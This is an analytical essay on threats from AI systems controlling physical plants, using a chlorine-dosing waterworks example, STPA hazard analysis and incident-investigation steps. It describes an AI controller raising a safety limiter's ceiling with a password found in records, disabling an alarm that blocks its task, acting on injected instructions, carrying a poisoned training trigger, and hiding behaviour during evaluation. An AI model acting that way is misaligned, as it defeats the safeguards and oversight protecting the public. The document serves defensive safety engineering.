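# Misjudgment, manipulation and active attack: analysing the threats from AI-controlled critical systems

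## AI controllers and the three threats

An AI controller is an AI system that reads sensor data and issues commands to a physical system. AI controllers now drive taxis, dose chemicals at waterworks and steer attack drones through the last stretch of flight. Unlike a chatbot, an AI controller produces output that a machine carries out, often before any person has looked at it.

A controller can issue a dangerous command because it made a mistake, because an outsider manipulated it, or because it is working against the devices that restrain it. *Governable AI* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) calls these threats misjudgment, manipulation and active attack, though safety and security engineers made similar distinctions long before.

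### The control loop

The controller is one part of a loop. In a car approaching a pedestrian, one turn of the loop runs like this:

1. Sensors, such as cameras, radar and GPS, measure the state of the car and the road.
2. The AI controller turns the measurements into an estimate of the situation (a person is stepping off the kerb), predicts what will happen next and chooses an action.
3. The controller issues a command, such as a braking force.
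4. A safeguard passes, reduces or blocks the command. A safeguard is anything outside the AI's own decision-making whose purpose is to stop or limit a dangerous command.
5. An actuator, here the brake, turns the command into a physical effect.
6. The physical process responds. The car slows, the sensors measure the new speed, and the next turn begins.

The ordinary loop that Wang and colleagues describe has three steps. They propose adding a fourth, in which a module checks every command against fixed rules.

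Feedback from the last step to the first corrects many small errors. If the car brakes too gently, the next speed reading shows it. But the loop must also finish in time. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that learn, points out that the surroundings keep changing while the computer works, so a command that suited the measured situation can be out of date by the time the actuator carries it out.

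Whether a person can serve as the safeguard also depends on how fast the physical process runs. Wang and colleagues argue that people are too slow, because a processor core executes billions of instructions a second and a human needs at least 100 milliseconds to begin a movement. This argument is persuasive for a car at speed but much weaker for a waterworks, where the water sits in tanks for hours. In 2021, someone raised a chemical dose to a dangerous level at the waterworks in Oldsmar, Florida. Officials there said the change would have taken 24 to 36 hours to affect the supply, according to CyOTE (2025), a US programme that studies attacks on industrial equipment. The extra hours help only if somebody notices that something is wrong.

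### How much the AI decides today

Among vehicles, Waymo's robotaxis leave almost everything to the AI. The software drives with nobody at the wheel, though remote staff can advise a car that cannot resolve a situation. The company's fully autonomous service reached 14 cities in September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In California alone, Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides that month, according to the state regulator's data in Hubbard (2026), *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*.

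*K-water AI·DT Water Treatment Plant* (Shin, 2025) describes AI control of all eight treatment processes at the Hwaseong plant in South Korea, which is owned by the state water corporation, K-water. The models make new predictions every one to five minutes. For disinfection, they predict how long the water will stay in the settling basin and how much chlorine will evaporate, and the system sets the injection rate accordingly. Operators used to set chemical doses from laboratory tests and reference tables, and needed more than half an hour to respond to a sudden change in the water. K-water advertises the new arrangement as "zero human error", which may well be true because humans now set few doses, but the claim does not cover how often the models err.

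A1-HRD (2025), a network of Asian waterworks whose members visited Hwaseong in October 2024, also reported that human involvement in the chemical injection rates was minimal at the plant, which had 25 employees. Staff still make some decisions, and the contractor MakinaRocks' announcement *Deploying generative AI in security-sensitive operational environments using AI OS ‘Runway’* (2026) describes a project to help K-water's operators understand the AI's recommendations and decide faster. *수자원공사, 베트남에 제2호 AI 정수장 기술 수출…하노이 송둥정수장 도입* (주, 2026) reports that the technology is also being exported. After a first installation in Ho Chi Minh City in April 2026, K-water signed a contract for a Hanoi plant that can produce 300,000 cubic metres a day, where the AI will predict and control the doses of coagulant and chlorine.

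The AI that guides weapons often has a narrower role. Attack drones in Ukraine use Skynode S, a flight computer made by Auterion. A human pilot picks the target over a video link, and machine-vision software can then lock on to it and steer the final approach. The pilot therefore makes the gravest decision, and the AI steers only briefly. But the software takes over because jamming may cut the radio link near the target, and if it does, the pilot can no longer call the drone off.

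### The definitions

Wang and colleagues define the threats in terms of the loop. In misjudgment, the AI unintentionally issues unsafe commands because of perception errors or hallucinations (outputs with no basis in the data). In manipulation, it issues malicious commands because an outsider has manipulated or compromised the system. In an active attack, the AI itself bypasses, disables or subverts a safety mechanism.

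The definition of misjudgment needs to be slightly broader to cover prediction errors. A controller can perceive the present correctly but predict the next minute wrongly. If that error leads to an unsafe command, the command is also a misjudgment, because nobody intended it.

The second definition, of manipulation, shifts within the paper. In the introduction it covers unsafe commands issued "with malicious intent", whoever's intent that may be, while the threat model requires an external manipulator. An AI that deliberately orders something harmful but leaves every safeguard alone therefore fits the introduction's definition but has no place in the threat model. This is one of the borderline cases that any classification of causes has to settle. The threat model's version is still more useful, because it ties manipulation to an outsider, and a designer can try to keep outsiders out.

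Unlike misjudgment and manipulation, which describe where a command came from, active attack describes what the AI does to a safeguard. It can begin well before any dangerous command. For instance, an AI might switch off an alarm a week before it needs the alarm to be silent.

Wang and colleagues want defences to hold even against an AI that deliberately seeks catastrophe and has "infinite intelligence", including full knowledge of the system's source code. No real controller fits that description. Cryptographers make a similar assumption when they suppose that the enemy knows everything about a cipher except the key. In both cases, a defence that holds under the assumption does not depend on guesses about how capable or hostile the attacker is. However, assuming an all-knowing, hostile AI does not help a designer judge which threats a particular plant is likely to meet.

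K-water's plant shows why that judgment is worth making. Shin lists random forests and nearest-neighbour methods among its models, which learn from one to three years of plant records. These models map measurements to predictions. They can be wrong, and an outsider can feed them false data, but they have no evident way to represent a safeguard, let alone plan a way around it. Active attack becomes a practical worry when more general models enter the control loop. That is happening in robotics, where Gao and colleagues describe language models that select which of a robot's skills to execute. At K-water, the MakinaRocks project places a generative model next to the control system to explain things to operators.

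### Safety, security and the threat that fits neither

In engineering, safety means protection against accidents. A safety engineer lists the ways parts can fail, estimates how often each failure happens and how much harm it does, and adds protection until the remaining risk is tolerable. Gao and colleagues similarly define safety as keeping risks within stated limits. The method relies on failures occurring independently of the state of the defences. For example, a valve should be no more likely to stick when its backup is out for repair. If two protections fail independently, each once in a thousand demands, both fail together about once in a million demands.

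Security is protection against adversaries, who can wait to attack until the backup valve is out for repair. They look for the weakest point and try again after a failure. They can also defeat both protections together if the two share a password, and the one-in-a-million figure then no longer applies. Security engineers therefore ask what an attacker could reach, and with what access and skill, and try to close those routes.

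Misjudgment is a safety problem, manipulation is a security problem, and active attack is both. It arises by accident, when training unintentionally produces a controller that subverts its own safeguards, but that controller then behaves like an adversary. Past failure rates are a poor guide to this threat, since the AI may act only when an opportunity arises. The usual security perimeter does not help much either, because the controller is already inside it, holds valid credentials, and does work that the plant depends on.

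An AI controller that threatens the system it runs is in many ways like an insider threat, which the security field has long known. CISA's *Compromise of U.S. Water Treatment Facility*, the US cybersecurity agency's advisory on the Oldsmar case, mentions "corrupt insiders" alongside outside attackers. Dividing up privileges, logging every action and requiring a second approval make sense against both an AI and an employee. But an employer can vet employees and deter them with the prospect of dismissal or prison, and it is unclear what the equivalents would be for an AI controller. If the second approval comes from another copy of the same model, both copies may also share the same defect. Wang and colleagues label all three threats "security threats", which leaves out these differences, especially for misjudgment.

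### A chlorine dose, three ways

The three threats can be compared using a simplified waterworks, where an AI sets the chlorine dose once a minute. Chlorine kills germs, and some must remain in the water to protect it on the way to the tap. The AI must keep this residual between 0.2 and 4 milligrams per litre.

Both figures come from US rules, but the example applies them minute by minute, which is stricter than the law. eCFR's *Disinfection*, the federal text for plants that draw on surface water, allows the residual in water entering the pipes to stay below 0.2 for up to four hours. The ceiling of 4.0 appears in J. J. Keller's *Maximum residual disinfectant levels* (2024), a reprint of the federal limits. According to J. J. Keller's *Compliance requirements*, regulators apply that ceiling to a running annual average, which an hour at double the ceiling would hardly change.

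The rules also allow for cases where a hard ceiling or a shutdown would be unsafe. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) lets a plant exceed the chlorine ceiling for as long as necessary to protect public health. Plants that do not filter their water may install an automatic shut-off that triggers when the residual falls below 0.2, unless the state finds that cutting the supply would create an unreasonable health risk or interfere with fighting fires.

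The arithmetic of the example is simple. Impurities in the water use up some of the chlorine, an amount that engineers call the chlorine demand, so

residual = (chlorine added ÷ water flow) − chlorine demand.

Suppose 10,000 litres pass the dosing point each minute and the demand is 1 milligram per litre. If the pump adds 20 grams a minute, the dose is 2 milligrams per litre and the residual is 1 milligram per litre, well within the limits.

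An independent limiter between the controller and the pump restricts the pump to 50 grams a minute, whatever the controller's commands, which caps the dose at 5 milligrams per litre. As long as the demand at this plant never drops below 1 milligram per litre, the residual cannot exceed 4. The limiter does not prevent a dose that is too small. CISA recommends independent protections like this limiter, such as a chemical pump too small to deliver a dangerous amount, but Shin's account of the K-water system mentions none. The limiter in this example is electronic, and engineers can raise its ceiling over the plant's network in case contamination requires extra chlorine.

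If the controller orders 90 grams a minute on a day when the demand is 1, and the pump delivers that amount, the dose is 9 and the residual is 8, twice the ceiling. Misjudgment, manipulation and active attack can each lead to this order.

In a case of misjudgment, sediment coats a sensor and makes clear water look like floodwater. The controller predicts a demand of 8 and orders 90 grams to leave a residual of 1. It calculates the dose correctly, but from a false reading of the water. The limiter cuts the order to 50 grams, so the residual rises only to 4.

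In the manipulation case, the sensor is clean, but an outsider has broken into the plant's network and replaced the sensor's readings with those of floodwater. The controller computes the same 90 grams for the same reason. The limiter cuts this order too, unless the outsider has first used the same network access to raise the limiter's ceiling.

In the active attack scenario, the readings are accurate and nobody has broken in. This time the controller is a general-purpose model with access to the plant's files. Its training penalised low residuals far more heavily than high ones, and it has come to treat the limiter as an obstacle to a generous margin. It finds an engineer's password in a maintenance record, raises the limiter's ceiling to 100 grams and orders 90 grams.

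Whenever the full 90 grams get through, the people who drink the water receive the same amount of chlorine and the pump records the same number, whatever the cause. That number may not reveal the cause, as the Oldsmar incident illustrates. No AI set the dose there. Someone used the control software to increase the sodium hydroxide (lye), a caustic chemical, and staff noticed at once and put it back. CISA's advisory attributes the change to unidentified intruders, but adds that the FBI could not confirm that a targeted intrusion had started the incident. CyOTE treats the case as an attack and identifies six techniques that the attackers used. Turning the dose down was the correct response under either account. The cause still matters to the designer, even though the dose is equally harmful each time.

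## Sorting a dangerous command by its cause

To sort dangerous commands by cause, a designer first needs a list of the commands and the ways each could come about. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from safety engineering, produces both. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) divides the method into four steps: naming the losses and hazards, drawing the control structure, listing the unsafe control actions, and working out the scenarios that could lead to harm.

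Older methods usually start from parts that fail. *Chlorine Safety in Water Treatment*, for example, uses a fault tree, a diagram that works backwards from an accident to its causes. It traces chlorine releases to damaged equipment, corrosion, departures from the design and mishandling. This approach suits a leaking cylinder but is less helpful when an AI controller orders too much chlorine because its training penalised low doses too heavily. No part of that controller is broken. Leveson and Thomas instead treat safety as a control problem. In their view, an accident can happen whenever the control loop fails to keep the process within its limits, even if every component works as built.

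### From losses to unsafe commands

A loss is any outcome that the people with a stake in the system find unacceptable. At the waterworks in the chlorine example, the obvious losses are that people fall ill from the water or that the supply stops. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if outside conditions are at their worst. The waterworks has three main ones:

- Water enters the pipes with more than 4 milligrams of chlorine per litre.
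- Water enters the pipes with less than 0.2 milligrams of chlorine per litre.
- No water enters the pipes.

The list of hazards leaves out possible causes, such as a fouled sensor or an intruder. Leveson and Thomas keep causes out of this step because naming some early makes it easy to overlook others. The hazards are the same whether a fault or an attack causes them. *Evaluating Cascading Impact of Attacks on Resilience of Industrial Control Systems* (2019) models an attacker who controls every sensor and actuator at SWaT, a small working treatment plant that researchers in Singapore use to study attacks. The physical dangers in that model are overflowing tanks and pumps that run dry, which a stuck valve could also cause.

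Next, the analyst draws the control structure, a diagram of who commands what and who receives which feedback. SWaT has six stages, of which chemical dosing is the second, according to *Toward 'verifying' a Water Treatment System* (2017), so a diagram of the whole plant would contain many loops, but this example needs only the dosing loop. The AI sends a dose order to the limiter, the limiter passes an order to the pump, and sensors report back to the AI and the operators. Engineers above this loop set the limiter's ceiling and can retrain the AI or turn it off.

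The AI therefore appears twice in the diagram, as the controller of the chlorine and as something the engineers and the limiter control. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) points out that AI can play both roles in one system. An analyst who draws the AI only as a controller is likely to miss active attack, in which the control over the AI fails.

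The third step lists unsafe control actions, which are commands that lead to a hazard in a particular context. There are four kinds, and at the waterworks they apply to both the engineers' ceiling setting and the AI's dose order. The water flow is the same as before. Doses are in grams per minute and chlorine demand is in milligrams per litre.

| Kind of unsafe action | The AI's dose order | The engineers' ceiling setting |
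|---|---|---|
| Missing | Demand rises from 1 to 2, but no new order follows. The pump stays at 20 grams and the residual falls to 0. | The ceiling stays at 50 grams during a flood that raises demand to 8. |
| Given when it is unsafe | The AI orders 90 grams when demand is 1. | Engineers raise the ceiling to 100 grams when demand is 1. |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The order for extra chlorine arrives after the floodwater has passed the dosing point. | Engineers lower the ceiling to 50 grams before the flood ends. |
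| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The AI keeps ordering 90 grams after demand has fallen from 8 to 1. | Does not apply, because a setting is a single command with no duration. |

Leveson and Thomas call these four kinds "provably complete" as a list of the ways a command can be unsafe. The list does not cover why a command is unsafe, and there may be any number of reasons.

The analyst then turns each entry into a constraint. At this plant, each milligram per litre takes 10 grams a minute, so a safe order must lie between

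10 × demand + 2 and 10 × demand + 40 grams a minute.

On a normal day with a demand of 1, the safe range is 12 to 50 grams. In a flood with a demand of 8, it is 82 to 120 grams. The two ranges do not overlap, so no fixed ceiling suits both days. A ceiling of 50 grams prevents an overdose on the normal day but blocks every safe order during the flood. This is why the engineers need to be able to raise the ceiling, and why an intruder or an AI that can also raise it is so dangerous.

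To keep causes out of the table, the analyst describes the true state of the water in each entry rather than what the controller believes. The analyst writes "when demand is 1", not "when the AI mistakes clear water for floodwater". The analyst also lists an unsafe order even if the limiter would cut it, since the limiter may fail. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) does the same for the most advanced AI systems, leaving causes and mitigations until later. The order for 90 grams therefore appears once in the table, although misjudgment, manipulation and active attack can all produce it.

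### Tracing a command back to its cause

In the fourth step, the analyst asks why an unsafe command would occur. Leveson and Thomas give four general reasons: the controller breaks down, its method of choosing commands is flawed, it receives an unsafe instruction from another controller, or its model of the process is wrong. A correct command can also go wrong on its way to the process. To cover security, the analyst also asks whether an adversary could cause each of these problems, for instance by faking a reading or blocking a command.

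For the 90 grams of chlorine, this sorting gives four cases. Two are the fouled sensor and the faked readings from the earlier example. In the third, the AI assesses the water correctly but orders too much chlorine because its training penalised low residuals too heavily. In the fourth, the AI orders 20 grams, but an intruder sends a separate command to the pump, which delivers 90.

In the last scenario, the AI issued no unsafe command. The intruder sabotaged the plant, and could have done the same at a plant with no AI. It is therefore worth checking that the AI sent a command before assigning it to one of the three threats.

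A scenario also needs to include everything that had to go wrong. Leveson and Thomas warn that the most common mistake is to list single factors, which hides how they combine. An overdose at the example plant requires both an excessive order and a raised ceiling, and these may have different causes. For instance, sediment may coat the sensor in a week when the engineers have forgotten to lower the ceiling after a flood. Similarly, in the handbook's own example, an adversary sends a command that switches an aircraft's brakes to an alternate mode, and the brake computer's later commands then have no effect. The analyst should sort each unsafe action separately before describing the combination.

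STPA was designed for safety, and its security extensions do not always treat the attacker as a separate cause. *A Comparative Risk Analysis on CyberShip System with STPA-Sec, STRIDE and CORAS* (2022) applies one such extension to a ship's ballast controls and treats cyber-attacks as events that the ship is "mis-designed" to experience, not as events that come from outside. This helps a designer, who can change the ship but not the attacker. It is less useful for sorting causes, because it makes a design flaw that let an intruder in harder to distinguish from one that let sediment build up.

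The handbook's question about adversaries also assumes that the adversary is someone other than the controller. Barrett and colleagues come closer to active attack in one scenario, where an AI has different goals from its designer and obeys a shutdown command only when doing so does not interfere with its own goals. But they study people controlling an AI, and they leave out automated AI controllers and malevolent humans. At an AI-run waterworks, the analyst also has to ask at every point, "Could the controller itself have done this on purpose?"

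The answer may change when the plant replaces its model. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) includes the requirement that safeguards always match or exceed the deployed model's capabilities and autonomy. For instance, the limiter's password stored in a maintenance record becomes a weakness once the plant installs a model that can read the record.

Even a careful analyst will miss some scenarios. Barrett and colleagues know of no hazard analysis that can guarantee finding every hazard. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal structure for this step, partly because newcomers get stuck on it and partly so that reviewers can look for gaps.

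### Three questions for each scenario

After writing the scenarios, analysts can sort most of them by asking whether anyone intended the harm, who did if so, and whether the target was the command or the safeguard.

Here, an AI intends an effect if it chooses an action because of that effect and would choose differently if the action no longer had it. This definition doesn't require any view about the AI's inner life. For example, an AI intends to get past the limiter if it raises the limiter's ceiling only when the ceiling is in its way, but not if it resets the ceiling by accident while updating other settings. The first question should therefore cover whether the AI intended to remove a safeguard, as well as whether it intended to harm people.

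| Who intended it | Target: the command | Target: the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Misjudgment | Accidental loss of a safeguard, such as a ceiling that engineers forgot to lower |
| An outsider, acting through the AI | Manipulation | Manipulation aimed at a safeguard |
| The AI | No category in the Governable AI threat model | Active attack |

The cell without a category reflects Wang and colleagues' two definitions of manipulation, one based on malicious intent and the other on outside manipulation. The gap is awkward because one of their examples of a hostile AI steers a vehicle into obstacles, which it could do without interfering with a safeguard.

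Engineers should treat deliberate harm by the AI as a fourth kind of cause. A working limiter restrains deliberate harm just as it restrains a misjudgment. But engineers should respond as they would to an active attack, because cleaning a sensor will not change what the AI is trying to do, and its next harmful order may be one the limiter allows.

### Other ways to divide the causes

Computer scientists drew up a much finer classification two decades ago. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004), in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, define a fault as the judged or supposed cause of an error. They sort faults from eight viewpoints:

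- whether the fault arises in development or in use
- whether it is inside or outside the system
- whether nature or people caused it
- whether it affects hardware or software
- whether its objective was malicious
- whether it was deliberate
- whether it came from accident or incompetence
- whether it is permanent or temporary

With two options each, these give 256 combinations, of which Avižienis and colleagues consider 31 likely.

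Their most useful distinction here is between acting deliberately and acting maliciously. An operator may break a procedure on purpose without realising what damage will follow, and a developer may knowingly accept a weakness to save money. Both faults are deliberate but not malicious. Sorting faults by intent alone would wrongly group these with either sabotage or honest slips.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes four areas of risk. In misuse, the user is the adversary and instructs the AI to cause harm against the developer's wishes. In misalignment, the AI is the adversary and knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend. Mistakes are harms the AI causes unknowingly, as when an AI running a power grid overloads a line because it does not know the line needs maintenance. Structural risks come from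 interactions among many people, organisations or AI systems, with no single one at fault. The paper states that these areas overlap and do not cover every risk. For risks that span several areas, it suggests combining the defences from each.

This scheme depends heavily on what it means for an AI to "know" something. Shah and colleagues call a reason for a harmful output intrinsic if it is present in the AI or its training process, and extrinsic if it lies in surroundings that the AI was not told about. Harm for intrinsic reasons that the designers would not endorse is misalignment, even if the AI could not put those reasons into words. One advantage of this definition is that engineers can look for misalignment by examining the model, whereas they have to study the wider deployment to find the other risks. The definition also makes misalignment very broad. A dosing model that orders too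 much because of a badly chosen training penalty would count as misaligned, even if it has no plan.

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), based at MIT, collects risks from other people's work and sorts them by entity (human or AI), intent and timing, with an "other" option for each. A risk is intentional if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal. The March 2026 version contains 1,725 risks from 74 documents, and its compilers could classify 1,480 of them in this way. They attributed 42% to AI and 38% to humans, and classed 35% as intentional and 35% as unintentional. The remaining 30% or so had no clear intent, even though the original writers were free to specify one. These figures show what writers on AI worry about, not how often anything happens.

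Four scenarios from the waterworks show where the schemes disagree.

| Scenario | Three threats | Avižienis and colleagues | Shah and colleagues | Slattery and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sediment misleads the AI | Misjudgment | Natural fault | Mistake | AI, unintentional |
| An intruder fakes the readings | Manipulation | Malicious fault during use | Mistake by definition, despite the adversary | Human, intentional |
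| A bad training penalty leads to overdoses | Misjudgment | Nonmalicious development fault | Misalignment | AI, unintentional |
| The AI raises the limiter's ceiling to get past it | Active attack | Nonmalicious development fault | Misalignment | AI, intentional |

The faked readings fit DeepMind's scheme poorly. Its definitions class the AI's order as a mistake, because the intruder is not a user giving instructions and the AI does not know that the order is harmful. Yet Shah and colleagues recommend ordinary safety engineering for mistakes because mistakes involve no adversary, and the intruder is one. They also set mistakes aside because they focus on harm to humanity as a whole, and they explicitly exclude a self-driving car crash. A waterworks manager cannot adopt that priority, since a single bad dose matters there.

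None of these schemes records whether the target was the command or the safeguard. The three-way division does, and this is its main advantage, because a designer can use it to determine whether the limiter will still be working when the dangerous order arrives. The other schemes better describe how the fault got there and what kind of intent lay behind it.

### Five borderline cases

Some cases still fall between the categories. Suppose an outsider slips false records into the plant data that engineers use to train the model. The model works normally until a rare pattern of readings appears, and then orders 90 grams. The outsider may have left years ago, and the readings are accurate. This is manipulation, because an outsider intended the harmful command. Avižienis and colleagues would call the hidden trigger a logic bomb, a fault that stays dormant until something triggers it. By Shah and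 colleagues' definition, it would be misalignment, because they count faulty training data as an intrinsic reason. Both labels are informative, because an outsider created the fault but it is now in the model. Closing the original breach would leave the trigger in every copy.

In another case, a general-purpose model reads a supplier's message containing hidden instructions to raise the limiter's ceiling, and follows them. This is manipulation aimed at a safeguard, because an outsider chose the target and the AI would have left the limiter alone without the message. What the AI did also fits Wang and colleagues' definition of active attack, since it disabled a safeguard. The designer still needs the defences against active attack, because a limiter that the AI can reconfigure is equally exposed whether the AI acts on its own or on instructions in a message.

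An AI may also silence an alarm only because the alarm blocks its task. Suppose the alarm pauses dosing whenever the water turns cloudy, and the AI turns it off to keep the chlorine steady. The AI does not seek to harm anyone, but it has deliberately disabled a safeguard, which is all the definition of active attack requires. Calling this a misjudgment would suggest that better sensors or more accurate predictions would help, but the AI may predict the water perfectly and still turn off the alarm. "Attack" may still seem a harsh word, since the AI is acting much like an operator who breaks a procedure to get the job done.

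An authorised operator who orders the AI to poison the water is hard to place in the three-way division, because the operator is not an outsider and has neither deceived the AI nor broken into it. Manipulation is the closest match, but only if "outsider" means anyone outside the AI. The case fits DeepMind's category of misuse exactly, and Avižienis and colleagues count operators who exceed their rights as intruders. The usual defences against manipulation will not help much, because the login is genuine and the message is authentic. The limiter would still help, as would a rule that a second person must approve large changes, provided that the operator cannot override these safeguards alone.

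Finally, a command can do harm even when every rule allows it. On a normal day, an order for 10 grams passes the limiter and leaves no chlorine in the water. During a flood, with the ceiling still at 50 grams, every order that the limiter allows leaves no chlorine. Avižienis and colleagues call this a specification fault, in which the system complies with its specification but the specification is wrong. They add that people may recognise such a fault only after it has done damage. Wang and colleagues assume that humans can write adequate rules for foreseeable risks and update them as needed, so their guarantees do not cover this case.

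The missing rule is usually a misjudgment by the people who wrote the rules, but the AI's order needs sorting separately. The AI may also have misjudged, an intruder may have faked the readings, or the AI may have chosen 10 grams because it knew the limiter would let it through. An AI that wants to do harm has good reason to look for harmful commands that the limiter allows, since it then doesn't need to attack the safeguard.

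### Sorting after an incident

Analysts use STPA to look for dangers in advance. Its developers also have a method for accidents that have already happened, Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory (CAST). Investigators using any method can separate many causes by following the command back around the control loop.

Investigators can sort a dangerous command by its cause only if the plant kept the right records. They need the raw sensor readings, everything the AI received (including any text), its version and its orders, the limiter's settings, the pump's actual output, and every login. They also need to know where the training data came from. Shah and colleagues recommend logging and auditing an AI as if it were an untrusted insider. The logs should therefore be on a machine the AI cannot write to, because an AI that can change a limiter's ceiling may also be able to change the record of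 that change.

After 90 grams of chlorine have gone into the water, the investigation might proceed as follows:

1. Compare the AI's order with the pump's output. If the AI ordered 20 grams, the cause lies between the AI and the water.
2. Compare the reading at the sensor, the reading that reached the AI and a laboratory test of a stored water sample. If the first two differ, something changed the reading on the way. If they agree with each other but not with the laboratory, the sensor is at fault.
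3. Feed the recorded inputs to an isolated copy of the same model, then replace the false reading with the true one. If the order drops from 90 grams to 20, the false reading explains it.
4. Remove the texts that the AI read, one at a time. If the harmful order disappears along with a supplier's message, the message probably contained an injected instruction.
5. If the AI raised the limiter's ceiling, repeat the run with a simulated ceiling that already allows 90 grams. If the AI now leaves the ceiling alone, it probably raised it in order to get past it.

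A replay that reproduces the behaviour is much more informative than one that does not, because a clean replay is weak evidence that the model is safe. Many general-purpose models vary their answers from run to run. If a model raises the ceiling in one run out of a hundred, there is a 37% chance that a hundred replays will all miss it, and a 5% chance that 300 will. The model may also behave differently because it recognises the replay as a test. Shah and colleagues describe this possibility as deceptive alignment, in which an AI with its own goals appears harmless while people evaluate it.

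It may sometimes be impossible to determine the cause of a dangerous command. A replay cannot distinguish records that an outsider falsified from records that a tired employee mistyped, because the same data produce the same model. Only the history of the data can help, and it may be incomplete. Sediment on a sensor looks the same whether it built up naturally or somebody put it there. At Oldsmar, the FBI could not confirm that a targeted intrusion had started the incident. Research data do not solve this problem. The SWaT dataset covers seven days of normal operation and four days under attack, so it can be used to test whether a method can detect an attack, but not whether it can distinguish an attack from an accidental fault.

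Each cause of a dangerous command calls for a different response. After a misjudgment, the engineers correct the faulty sensor, model or rule and retest the system on the case that went wrong. Other plants that use the same model should run the same test. After a manipulation, the engineers close the breach, change the passwords and check what else the intruder altered. They can put the AI back into service once they have confirmed that the model and its data are intact. If the outsider poisoned the training, the engineers need a new model.

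After an active attack, the engineers should withdraw every copy of the model and cancel its credentials, because a copy at another plant has the same tendencies even if it has not yet had a chance to act on them. Retraining the model until it stops raising the ceiling is risky. Shah and colleagues warn that training an AI against the monitor that catches it may teach it to hide bad behaviour instead of stopping it.

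If the evidence does not settle the cause, the engineers have to weigh two possible errors. They could treat a misjudgment as an active attack and take a useful controller out of service at every plant that runs it, or treat an active attack as a misjudgment and put a controller that works against its safeguards back in charge of the chlorine. At a waterworks, the second error is usually worse, because people can set the doses themselves, as K-water's operators used to. It therefore makes sense to keep the model disconnected while active attack remains a serious possibility, and to repair the sensor and change the passwords in the meantime. A car in traffic or a drone in flight has no slow manual alternative, so its designers need to decide in advance what it will do when the AI has to be cut off.

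## Misjudgment: measuring error and limiting its effects

Misjudgment is the easiest of the three threats to measure because past errors help predict future ones. How well they do so depends on what caused them.

### Where errors come from

Some errors occur because sensors cannot detect part of a scene. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi struck a child near a school in Santa Monica. The child had run into the road from behind a double-parked SUV and had minor injuries, according to NHTSA (2026), the US vehicle safety regulator. A controller can identify every visible object in a street and still misjudge the scene by treating the hidden parts as empty. Some properties of visible objects are also hard to judge. Gao and colleagues point out that an image may show an object's shape but leave its mass and friction uncertain.

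Unfamiliar situations cause errors even when the sensors work. K-water's system uses random forests, among other methods. A standard random forest predicts by averaging outcomes from its training records, so it can never predict a value higher than the highest one in those records. Suppose the highest chlorine demand on record at the example waterworks is 6 milligrams per litre, and a flood raises demand to 8. The forest predicts 6 at most. The AI aims for a residual of 1, so it orders at most 70 grams a minute, when the water needs at least 82. No chlorine reaches the pipes, even though no part of the system has malfunctioned.

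The process can also drift slowly away from the records. If new farms upstream change the river, the same sensor readings may correspond to a slightly higher demand each week. If the residual falls by 0.01 milligrams per litre per day, it drops from 1 to the lower limit of 0.2 in 80 days, and no single day's change would alarm anybody. A plant will catch this if it measures the residual and corrects the dose, but not if it relies on the model's prediction.

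Language models add another kind of error because they can invent facts. They produce text that their training made likely, and they state guesses as confidently as facts they have checked. If asked whether a drain valve is closed, a model may say yes without checking the valve's sensor, because valves in maintenance records usually are closed. The system then bases its next command on that answer. Checking the wording does not solve the problem. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From bits to atoms*, a survey of safety in robots and other AI systems with bodies, warn that an instruction with no harmful language can still lead to a dangerous physical action.

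Finally, a controller can perceive a danger but respond too weakly. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that Waymo recalled software in May 2026 because its cars, on faster roads, might detect a flooded lane and slow down but not stop. Better cameras would not have corrected this fault, which lay in how the cars responded to water they had detected.

### What testing can prove

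Suppose a controller fails with an unknown probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 300 clean trials, an engineer can say with 95% confidence that the controller fails less than once in a hundred. The same rule works for hours of operation.

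Testing takes discouragingly long when the target failure rate is very low. Safety standards limit some of the most critical functions to roughly one dangerous failure in 100 million hours, or 10⁻⁸ per hour. Demonstrating that rate with 95% confidence takes about 3 × 10⁸ hours without a failure, or about 34,000 years for one unit. A fleet of 4,488 cars, the number in Waymo's latest recalls, would need to drive day and night for more than seven and a half years. If one failure occurs during the test, the upper bound on the failure rate after n hours rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and the test takes over half as long again.

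All of this assumes that later use resembles the tests. A million hours of testing in dry weather put no bound on the failure rate in snow. Simulation makes it easy to add hours, but the resulting bound applies to the simulator, and someone has to show that the simulator matches the road. New software raises the same problem, because the old version's failure-free hours count towards the new version only if the change did not affect the failure rate.

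The trials also have to be independent. If a hundred cars with the same software pass the same closed ramp on the same night, that is closer to one trial than to a hundred.

### The record of driverless cars

Waymo publishes the largest set of results on driverless cars. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The company compares their crashes with those expected of human drivers over the same distance. It estimates the human figure from police records in the same areas, giving more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most.

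| Crashes involving | Waymo | Expected of human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | about 3 | about 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any reported injury | about 183 | about 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| An airbag deploying in any vehicle | about 80 | about 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| An injured pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% | 84–97% |

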